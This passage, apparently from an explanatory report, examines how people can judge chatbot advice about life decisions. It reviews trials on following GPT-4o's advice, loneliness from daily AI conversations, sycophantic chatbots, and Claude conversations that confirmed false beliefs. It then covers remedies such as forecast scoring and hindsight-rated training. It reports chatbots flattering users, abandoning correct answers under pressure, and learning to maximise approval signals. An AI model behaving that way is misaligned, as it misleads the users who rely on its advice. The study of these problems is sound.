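Even a detailed response may be unreliable, because a chatbot that has been told the start-up closed can easily produce reasons why it was bound to fail. It also may not be able to report what produced its original answer. Users often can't tell an honest error from a deliberate slant, and the chatbot's account of its motives would not settle which it was.

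Ruth can partly get around this problem by asking her original question again in several new conversations, with saved memory switched off and without mentioning what happened. If the chatbot keeps recommending the job without asking about revenue, its apology hasn't changed its advice. If the company has since replaced the model, she will learn little about the one that advised her, but she will see how the new one, which she would now be relying on, handles the question.

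## What happened when people acted on AI advice about their lives

Most participants in the experiments described so far didn't have to live with the advice they took. They estimated dates, forecast river levels or imagined themselves in somebody else's story. A handful of recent studies are closer to Ruth's situation. People talked to a chatbot about their own lives, and researchers checked on them days or weeks later. Unlike Ruth, the researchers could also compare them with similar people who had a different conversation or none.

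### A trial of personal advice from GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In July 2025 the researchers recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the British population. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

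In eight of the nine groups, participants talked to the chatbot about a problem within the topic they had chosen. These groups differed in whether the researchers told the chatbot to emphasise safety, whether they told it to suggest concrete steps, and whether it could see the participant's personal details and answers. The ninth group, the control, talked to the chatbot about their hobbies or interests. A second AI model checked every reply and blocked any that looked harmful. The researchers also told participants to treat the advice with caution.

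Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to report how they were doing and whether they had followed the advice. In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The 95% interval for the difference is 10 to 22 percentage points.

The 75.6% figure measures something different from the laboratory finding that people typically move only 39% of the way towards advice. Luettgau and colleagues recorded a yes or a no, so someone who took up one suggestion out of ten could truthfully say yes. Participants had plenty of suggestions to choose from, since even the hobby chatbot made about 0.4 per exchange and the others made more.

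The answers also can't show that the chatbot changed what people did, since many of them may, like Ruth, already have been leaning that way. People were more likely to follow advice they had found surprising, which is one hint that the chatbot did more than repeat their plans to them. Its overall sycophancy had no detectable link with whether people followed its advice, although a later exploratory analysis linked flattery to a greater likelihood of following it.

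Experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice than inexperienced ones, which suggests that using chatbots had not taught them that such advice is poor. They may have learned that it is good, or people who are inclined to follow chatbots may use them more.

#### Reliance when more was at stake

Luettgau and colleagues had a language model rate the stakes of the main piece of advice, based on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take to carry out. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. They were slightly less likely to follow advice as the stakes rose, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice.

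The researchers take the fact that people followed the chatbot about equally often on serious and trivial questions as a possible sign that they misjudge when to rely on AI. But following it equally often made sense if its advice was equally good on both. Higher stakes are mainly a reason to check advice before acting on it, and a yes-or-no answer about whether people followed the advice doesn't show whether they checked it first. Most of the problems were also fairly minor, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions as large as Ruth's.

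### Why followers thought the advice had helped

At the follow-up, participants also answered "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" on a five-point scale. In the advice groups, people who had followed the advice answered one point higher than people who hadn't. The gap was just as large among people who had talked about their hobbies, so the gap alone doesn't show that the chatbot's advice was good.

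| | Advice on a personal problem | Conversation about hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the chatbot's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| How much higher followers rated the advice than non-followers did | 1.00 point | 0.98 points |
| How much more followers' well-being had improved than non-followers' | 0.11 points | 0.17 points |

Suppose Ruth had been in one of the advice groups, had followed a suggestion about her career and felt better two weeks later. She would have credited the suggestion, just as someone in the hobby group would have credited a suggestion about board games. Followers' approval is therefore no sign that advice about their problems helped them more than suggestions about hobbies would have. In terms of the earlier calculation, the likelihood ratio of their approval is close to 1.

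The gap could have appeared even if the advice wasn't good. The wording of the question may explain part of it, since people who had followed no advice had little reason to say that "the advice you followed" had made them feel better. Participants may also have said they followed the advice and felt better because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. Luettgau and colleagues also suggest that people ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Ruth was bored and wanted to leave her job, so she might have been happier after almost any move, whoever recommended it.

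The well-being scores support the same conclusion. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, sleep and anxiety into one score, on which a point is roughly one standard deviation. Straight after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group, perhaps because they had been discussing a problem rather than something they enjoyed. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 points, with an interval from 0.07 points lower to 0.04 points higher, so any benefit was probably very small. How people felt straight after the conversation was therefore a poor guide to how they would feel later.

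People could learn no more about the quality of the advice from bad results than from good ones. In every group, roughly 6% to 8% of participants got markedly worse on short tests for depression or anxiety. Someone who became depressed after following the chatbot's advice about her marriage might well blame it, even though people who had only discussed their hobbies became depressed about as often.

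Giving the chatbot personal details helped slightly. It raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and it raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 points compared with the groups whose chatbot lacked the details. People who received personalised advice still ended up no better off than the hobby group.

#### What the trial leaves open

The advice may still have been useful. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so advice about problems and advice about hobbies might both have helped. Feeling better is also an imperfect test of whether advice was right, since someone who rightly ends a relationship may feel terrible three weeks later.

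Even professionals can find it difficult to tell whether personal advice is right. To build the filter, Luettgau and colleagues had clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors rate samples of AI advice from safe to severely harmful. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the subject, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Agreement was this low even though they had written guidelines and were judging only how harmful the advice was. If Ruth showed her conversation to two careers advisers, they might well disagree about it.

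The filter stopped potentially harmful replies from reaching 22 participants, so the trial can't show whether people recognise harmful advice when they get it. The rest of the evidence depends on participants' own reports of what they did after one conversation with a model that OpenAI has since retired. Luettgau and colleagues see no sign of the algorithm aversion found in older experiments, but nobody in the trial received advice from a person, so the trial can't show which source people would have preferred.

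### A month of pleasant conversations

One conversation may be too little to do much good or harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the sample included 12,365 people and that those who had the daily conversations enjoyed them and rated them as more pleasant than the control group rated theirs.

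By the end of the month, this group was lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group. They also reported more depressive feelings and ate more of their dinners alone. Their enjoyment at the time was therefore a misleading sign of how they would fare.

A participant could hardly have discovered this herself, because each conversation was pleasant and a lonely month has many possible causes. The effects may also have been small. Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) set a target sample size large enough to detect differences of about 0.06 standard deviations. An effect of that size could matter across a population, but one person wouldn't notice it among the ordinary ups and downs of a month.

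Before the trial, the plan also listed ways the conversations might do harm. They might encourage people to dwell on their problems, or replace time with others. A chatbot that sided with users in their conflicts might also strengthen their grievances when it could have helped them make peace. Fréget and colleagues didn't collect the conversations, so they couldn't read them to see whether this had happened. They also had no record of what the chatbots recommended or whether anyone followed their advice. The trial is therefore better evidence about confiding in AI every day than about taking its advice. People who ask for advice only when they have a decision to make may fare differently.

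A smaller experiment, in which people stopped using AI, also supports the link with loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became less lonely relative to the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after they had gone back to using AI. Most participants used AI mainly to get things done, so bad personal advice probably doesn't explain the difference. Some said that without AI they had asked other people for help.

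People don't always stick with what feels pleasant, though. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which texting a chatbot improved students' moods, but only those who had texted another student were less lonely after two weeks. These students were also the most likely to keep texting after the study ended. They may have noticed that it was helping, or they may just have had someone expecting a reply.

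### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues did not show whether people would go on trusting an approving chatbot after the first conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) examined a closely related question by assigning 1,364 Americans to one of four groups for three weeks. Participants in three of the groups each had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the fourth group had none. Many conversations were about doubtful plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical approval could do some harm.

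After their conversations, users of the sycophantic version reported feeling better and more understood than users of the other two versions. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. Over the three weeks, they felt increasingly understood, even though the chatbot remembered nothing from earlier conversations.

Over the same period, they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version. They spent as much time with others as before, and the chatbot's style made no detectable difference to their emotional well-being. Their feelings at the time therefore did not match their later satisfaction with their dealings with others.

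The drop in satisfaction equals 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic version would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Even a user who noticed she was enjoying her friends' company less would have little reason to suspect the chatbot, and would be more likely to think her friends had become less understanding.

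Ibrahim and colleagues also found that users of the sycophantic version still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than users of the neutral version did. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just discussed a problem with the sycophantic version felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough. If Ruth feels that way about the start-up, she may never mention it to the friend who would have asked about its revenue.

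The neutral version was unlike most chatbots because the researchers used a second step to remove any approving language from its replies. An ordinary chatbot probably falls somewhere between the neutral and sycophantic versions, so replacing it with a more sycophantic one might make less difference than these figures suggest. This may also be why Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who compared a sycophantic chatbot with an ordinary one, liked the sycophantic one slightly less. The social satisfaction result was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

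Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective, so some people can evidently recognise more objective advice when they compare the alternatives.

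### Ratings before and after regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how users rate potentially harmful help. They searched 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from December 2025 for exchanges that could "disempower" users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or taking over actions that ought to express their own values. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle. Anthropic adds that these patterns mostly involve people who repeatedly ask for guidance on personal and emotionally charged decisions.

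Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs up more often than average, whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, judgements or actions.

The ratings were sometimes different when the conversation showed that the harm had happened. In one group, users had sent a partner, relative or ex a message that Claude had drafted, then come back to say that it hadn't sounded like them or that they should have trusted their intuition. They rated these conversations well below average. In another group, Claude had helped convince users of something false, such as that the police were secretly watching them, and some had lost money or ended relationships as a result. Users still rated these conversations above average, and most kept believing what Claude had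 confirmed.

People's approval at the time was a poor guide in both groups, but only those who regretted their messages found this out. People who message an ex-partner usually get a reply within hours, or learn just as much from not getting one, but someone who believes the police are watching can explain away almost anything that happens next.

The low ratings are weaker evidence of learning than they seem. Sharma and colleagues often identified harmful actions by the regret users expressed, so these conversations were almost certain to get poor ratings. Users who sent a message Claude drafted and were pleased with it don't count as harmed, and neither do those who regretted it a year later without telling Claude. The researchers also compared different conversations rather than tracking the same people over time, so they couldn't tell whether a user who complained that Claude had made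 her do something stupid asked it for advice again the next day.

Companies have used ratings like these to train chatbots, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training based partly on what people tend to like. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 invented messages designed to tempt it into taking over the user's judgement, then used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring reply to each message. This didn't change the share of disempowering replies much. The model didn't favour such replies as strongly as users' ratings might suggest, but it didn't discourage them either.

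### How long the studies lasted

The longest follow-up in any of these randomised experiments was about four weeks, but a career or a marriage can take years to judge. Luettgau and colleagues followed up with people after two to three weeks. Ruth needed two years to see what became of the start-up, roughly 35 to 50 times as long. Someone who resigned the day after talking to GPT-4o might still have been working out her notice at the final questionnaire.

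Short follow-ups can miss large effects. Levitt's coin-toss experiment would have missed them if it had ended after two months instead of six. If career and relationship advice takes about as long to affect well-being, the trial could have found no difference whether the advice was excellent or terrible.

The longest study of any kind lasted twelve months. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* covers more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. People who began using chatbots more for company later reported more loneliness when asked a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted using chatbots more, but not the reverse. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use or avoid a chatbot, so something else in people's lives could have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot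 use. They also studied only companionship, so their results don't show whether people who took a chatbot's advice about a job or a marriage were glad of it a year later.

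## What calibrated reliance can rest on

If Ruth needs about 400 outcomes to tell a good chatbot from a poor one, she has to use something else to decide how much to rely on it. A warning label isn't enough, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that warnings lowered trust without clearly changing what people concluded. Other evidence arrives sooner than outcomes or is more plentiful. Ruth can collect some of it herself, and the rest has to come from developers or outside evaluators.

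Researchers have run experiments on rewording questions, displaying an AI system's confidence, and training chatbots on ratings given in hindsight. Scoring forecasts, recording reasons, and preferring reversible choices are still only proposals for AI advice, supported by probability theory and older research on how people judge results.

### Checking what can be checked now

Ruth can't verify the recommendation to join the start-up, but she can verify some of the claims behind it. The chatbot might tell her that her notice period is one month and that the start-up made a profit last year. She can check both within an hour by reading her contract and the company's accounts.

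A check can improve the decision directly. If the accounts show a loss, Ruth should think again about the job, whatever she thinks of the chatbot. Each check also gives her feedback on whether the chatbot is correct. Suppose good chatbots get 95% of such facts right and poor ones 80%. A correct fact then multiplies the odds that her chatbot is good by 1.19 and an error multiplies them by 0.25, so she would need about 31 checks to reach odds of 19 to 1. At five facts per conversation, that takes six or seven conversations.

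People do use this kind of feedback, as Jones and colleagues' students did when they saw the right answers. But Ahn and colleagues found that people may overreact to the latest result, so Ruth would do better to keep a tally.

Ruth can't rely on the chatbot to check its own answers. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which adding "Are you sure?" led models to abandon correct answers. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) report that such follow-ups can change a model's answer 46% of the time and reduce its performance by 17%. If the answer changes, Ruth learns that the chatbot is easily swayed, but she still doesn't know which answer was right.

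The main weakness of checking facts is that they may be the easiest part of the advice to get right. A chatbot can get every clause of the contract right and still misjudge whether a company of twelve people will last. It can also mislead Ruth by leaving out facts that matter, even if everything it says is true, so it would help Ruth to ask what a careful advisor would have wanted to know.

### Putting the question from the other side

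Ruth told the chatbot that she was bored, and it may have encouraged her to leave for that reason alone. To find out, she can start a new conversation with saved memory switched off, give the same facts, and write as someone who would rather stay. If the chatbot now recommends staying, its answer depended on her preference.

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) uses nearly the same test for everyday advice. The researchers ask a model a neutral question, note its position, and then ask again while stating a preference for the opposite position, without giving any new argument. Leaving out new arguments is essential because, as *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) points out, a model that changes its answer in response to new evidence is behaving rationally rather than responding to social pressure from a user who sounds certain.

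*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on both sides of 1,591 conflicts posted on Reddit. A model rewrote each post from the other person's side. A consistent judge would clear at most one side. On average, the models cleared both in 48% of conflicts, with rates from 15% for versions of Claude and Gemini to 68% for a small Llama model.

A published score for Ruth's chatbot may not describe the product she uses, because researchers mostly test models through the interface that companies provide for software developers. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran the two-sided test through both that interface and the consumer versions. ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both sides 24 percentage points more often in the consumer version than through the developers' interface. DeepSeek's model cleared both sides less often in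 the consumer version (43%) than through the interface (82%).

Klem and Peters also sent every prompt to each consumer version three times. Whether a model cleared both sides was consistent across all three replies in 91% of cases, but subtler signs of sycophancy, such as softened criticism, were consistent in only 76%. One changed answer may therefore be chance, so Ruth should ask each version of her question more than once.

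The result also matters for her decision. Suppose she is 70% sure that she should join. If the chatbot agrees with whichever version she writes, she has learned nothing about the job and should stay at 70%. But suppose it gives the same recommendation both times, such consistent answers are right three times in four, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. She should then move to 88% if it recommends joining and to 44% if it recommends staying.

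A chatbot can pass this test and still be wrong. One that recommends start-ups to everybody would be consistent, and both versions contain only what Ruth knows. Asking a different chatbot may help a little. Some users in Noshin and colleagues' study reported that Claude or Gemini criticised prompts that ChatGPT had praised. Such disagreement is useful, but agreement is weaker evidence because chatbots tend to share the same bias.

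#### Wording that draws less sycophancy

Ruth can also try to prevent sycophancy by asking a question instead of stating her view. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, wrote 40 questions with no clear answer, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each into ten matching statements. Three models' replies to the statements scored about 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy than their replies to the questions, and the scores rose with the certainty the writer expressed. Having a model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only slightly.

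Choi and colleagues found no such benefit in romantic advice. They wrote 2,400 prompts about relationship problems and gave them to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Grammatical form made no systematic difference, and the models accepted the user's premises more readily after a follow-up question. The study is weaker in that its automated scores for accepting premises often differed from human ones, but its prompts look more like Ruth's than a sentence about pasta does. The two results may also be compatible, since a question can carry an opinion, as when someone who has already decided to quit asks, "How should I tell my boss I'm leaving?"

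Describing the problem as somebody else's has mixed effects. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote posts in the third person, GPT-4o still offered emotional validation to people in the wrong more often than human readers did, but the gap fell from 76 percentage points to 32. It told both sides of a conflict that they were not in the wrong almost as often as before (35%, down from 40%). Asking for two opposite perspectives did more to stop it from simply accepting the writer's account. Cheng and colleagues warn that users may not want two opposing answers on a sensitive subject, and Ruth would still have to choose between them.

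### Scoring forecasts

A decision has only one outcome, but it can yield many forecasts. Before she resigns, Ruth can list events that bear on the choice, set a date for each, and write down how likely she and the chatbot think they are. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, then shows how far off each of them was. It is the average of

(stated probability − result)²

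where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. An invented example shows how it works.

| Forecast | Chatbot | Ruth | Did it happen? | Chatbot's squared error | Ruth's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest customer renews by 31 March | 90% | 70% | No | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| The company raises new money by 30 June | 80% | 50% | No | 0.64 | 0.25 |
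| Ruth still enjoys the work on 30 June | 90% | 80% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Her pay arrives on time until 30 June | 95% | 90% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | | | | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Within six months, Ruth has some evidence that the chatbot is too hopeful about the company. Its forecasts have done worse than a guess of 50% on every question would have.

The score also removes the advantage of flattery. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster states p, the expected squared error is

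(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part of the expected error is zero only for a forecaster who states the true chance. If the chance is 60% and the chatbot tells Ruth 90% to please her, its expected error rises by 0.09. The second part is luck, which affects everyone equally when they answer the same question.

Four forecasts are still too few to judge by. Suppose the result a chatbot considers likelier happens 80% of the time if the chatbot is good and 60% if it is poor. Ruth would need about 32 independent forecasts to reach odds of 19 to 1 that hers is good. Forecasts about one company are not independent, and ten of them, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two, give less information than three independent ones. She would therefore need ten forecasts for each of about twelve decisions like this one. She can learn faster by asking for forecasts about other small companies whose results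 she can see without working there.

Forecasts can't show whether Ruth made the better choice. The chatbot might predict a company's funding very well but be unable to predict whether Ruth would be happier there. She can make the forecasts slightly more relevant to that choice by including events at the insurance company, such as whether its payroll department still exists in a year.

### Recording the reasons

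Ruth can also write down what she knows, what the chatbot recommends and why, and what is still unknown. If she records a one-in-three chance that the start-up will close, and it does, the record will make it harder for her to believe later that she had expected it to.

Notes alone probably won't prevent outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's participants had every relevant fact and still showed the bias. A better method is to give the notes to a friend who doesn't know how things turned out and ask whether the advice was sound.

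This takes an hour and a friend's help. The notes are the weak point, because people who have already decided may write reasons that justify their choice. Saving the original conversation helps, since the friend can then see what the chatbot did and didn't ask.

### Relying less where a choice is hard to reverse

When Ruth can't find out how good the advice is, she may be able to make its quality matter less. Suppose a job that suits her is worth 10 points, one that doesn't is worth −10, and staying is worth 0. If she can't go back to payroll, she should join only if the chance that the job suits her is above 50%. A chatbot that raises her estimate from a correct 45% to 60% then leads her to take a job she should turn down.

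If her employer will keep her current job open for three months, a bad fit might lose her only 2 points. She should then join if the chance of a good fit is above 17%, and the same inflated estimate does no harm. She would also learn more about the new job in those three months than any advisor could tell her.

Users don't seem to adjust their reliance to the stakes on their own. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, people followed advice about equally often whatever the stakes.

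Keeping a choice reversible takes time and negotiation. Staying put can also be irreversible, because the start-up won't hold its offer open for years. Levitt's hesitant participants benefited, on average, from making important changes. So the rule supports relying less on one advisor when a choice is final, but it doesn't support staying put in general.

### Pooling outcomes over many users

A company could learn in a year what would take Ruth four centuries by randomly giving people with career questions one of two versions of its chatbot, then asking all of them a year later how things had gone. If everyone acted on the advice and the success rates were 58% and 52%, as in the main example, the company would need about 1,080 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

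Many users would have made the same choice without the advice. If it changed the decisions of only 11%, as Levitt's coin toss did, the difference between the groups would shrink to 0.66 percentage points, and detecting it would take about 89,000 people in each group. Most researchers couldn't recruit that many, but it is a small fraction of a chatbot's billion users.

Random assignment matters here for the same reason as in Levitt's experiment. If users picked the version themselves, cautious people might choose the cautious one and then do well because they had savings.

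The UK trial suggests that such studies are feasible, because nearly all its participants came back and the researchers could detect effects too small for any participant to notice. Following people for a year would be harder. Users would have to tell a company how their marriages and careers had turned out, those who were doing badly might not reply, and the company might have replaced both versions by then.

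### Early indicators and the danger of optimising them

Developers can avoid the wait if they find an early measure that predicts how people will fare later. Recommendation services already do this. *GenRec* (2026) describes how Netflix rewards its system for short-term behaviour that has correlated with long-term satisfaction, because long-term measures are noisy and late. Pinterest's method, in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), also counts bad signs, such as opening an image for less than a second, after which people are more likely to leave the service at once.

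For career advice, an early indicator might be whether the user looked at the new employer's accounts before resigning, or whether, three months into the job, she would take it again. Researchers would first have to follow some users for years to see which indicators predict how things turn out. Even an obvious indicator can fail, as the early impressions of Levitt's participants barely predicted their later happiness.

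Even a good indicator can stop working once a company trains its chatbot to score well on it. Suppose the company rewards its chatbot whenever users report after a month that they are glad they took its advice. The chatbot could earn the reward by giving better advice, or by assuring users every week that they had chosen well. *Position* (2026) argues that training already has this problem, because developers use immediate signals such as engagement instead of delayed effects on well-being, and assistants become very good at maximising those signals.

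A measure that predicts an outcome can improve while the outcome gets worse. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths.

Developers could reduce the danger by keeping some indicators out of training, using them only as checks, and still following a sample of users until their outcomes are known. They should also be careful about borrowing indicators from entertainment, such as whether users come back. A lonely person who consults a chatbot every night would count as a success by that measure.

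### Stating confidence

An advisor can help users by telling them how sure it is, if its confidence is well calibrated. For example, when it says it is 70% sure, it should be right about 70% of the time. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs, saw an AI system's suggestion and confidence, and then answered again. The system was right 70% of the time in every group, but the confidence it displayed differed between groups.

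| Average confidence displayed | How often participants adopted the suggestion | Gain in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of only 10 points in either direction removed about 40% of the benefit. Only about a quarter of the people who saw inaccurate confidence noticed.

In a second experiment with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI's stated confidence was too high or too low and showed them the right answers during practice. About three quarters now recognised the problem. But they lost trust in the system's suggestions rather than adjusting for the error in its confidence. They ignored more of its good advice and did no better overall. It is therefore more useful for developers to correct the confidence than to tell users it is wrong.

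For life decisions, developers would have to test a chatbot's stated confidence on large numbers of forecasts, since Ruth can't tell from one start-up whether its 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee useful advice. If 55% of job moves turn out well, a chatbot that gives everyone a 55% chance of success is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose between two jobs.

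### Training on hindsight ratings

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which evaluators rate replies and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. An evaluator who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and a cheerful reply can make that guess too optimistic.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate a chatbot's advice. The chatbot advises a simulated customer, who decides what to buy, and another language model then simulates what happens. The simulation doesn't draw on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by making a product sound better than it is.

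Liang and colleagues tested the method on 200 people who shopped for products with help from a small Llama model. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The measure of true benefit was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

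| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants liked the two chatbots about equally at first, although one left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. Better training removed this fault, which users could not see at the time.

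The experiment was much simpler than Ruth's decision, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. To train a career advisor this way, developers would need a model that could predict how a start-up would fare and how Ruth would feel about it. In a simulation, unlike in life, they could run her case a thousand times to average out the luck, and run it again with her staying in payroll. But if the simulator overrates small companies, it will do so in every run, and the chatbot will learn to overrate them too. Liang and colleagues accept that complex decisions over long periods will need more adaptive simulations.

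A more direct remedy is to penalise sycophancy during training. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores a chatbot's replies during training on separate qualities, whose weights developers can read and change. The weight on sycophancy was positive, although the model's written principles discouraged sycophancy. Raising the penalty substantially reduced how much a chatbot's rating of a text depended on whether the user liked it. This should make a chatbot's agreement more informative, but it won't make the chatbot a better judge of start-ups.

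### Averages, transfer and the cost of distrust

Pooled results may not apply to Ruth. Suppose one version of a chatbot produces 6 points more good outcomes than another on average. It might do 10 points better for the 80% of users who have savings and 10 points worse for the 20% who don't. If Ruth has no savings, she should prefer the other version. Evaluators can report results for each group separately, but the estimate for users without savings would have more than twice the margin of error of the overall estimate. Ruth's own outcomes wouldn't reveal the difference either. The average is a sensible place for her to start, and she should depart from it when she can name a relevant difference between herself and most users, such as having no savings.

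A good record on questions Ruth can check may also not carry over to the ones she can't, and clients readily extend trust from easy topics to hard ones. Suppose that 60% of chatbots that are accurate about facts are also good at judging careers, compared with 40% of those that aren't. Even if Ruth is 95% sure that hers is accurate about facts, she should be only 59% sure that it is good at judging careers. More fact-checking could not raise that above 60%. Forecasts about whether small companies survive would be better evidence than answers about notice periods, because they test something closer to the judgement she needs.

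Caution also has drawbacks, as Li and colleagues' second experiment showed. Suppose Ruth would get 70% of a certain kind of question right by herself. Ignoring a good chatbot would lose her 20 right answers in every hundred, while always following a poor one would lose her 10. She therefore does better to follow the chatbot as soon as she is more than one-third sure it is good. If she waited until she was 95% sure, she would waste a lot of good advice. She should demand more evidence when wrongly moving would hurt her more than wrongly staying. This calculation doesn't apply if the chatbot agreed with both versions of her question, because its recommendation then only repeats her own opinion.
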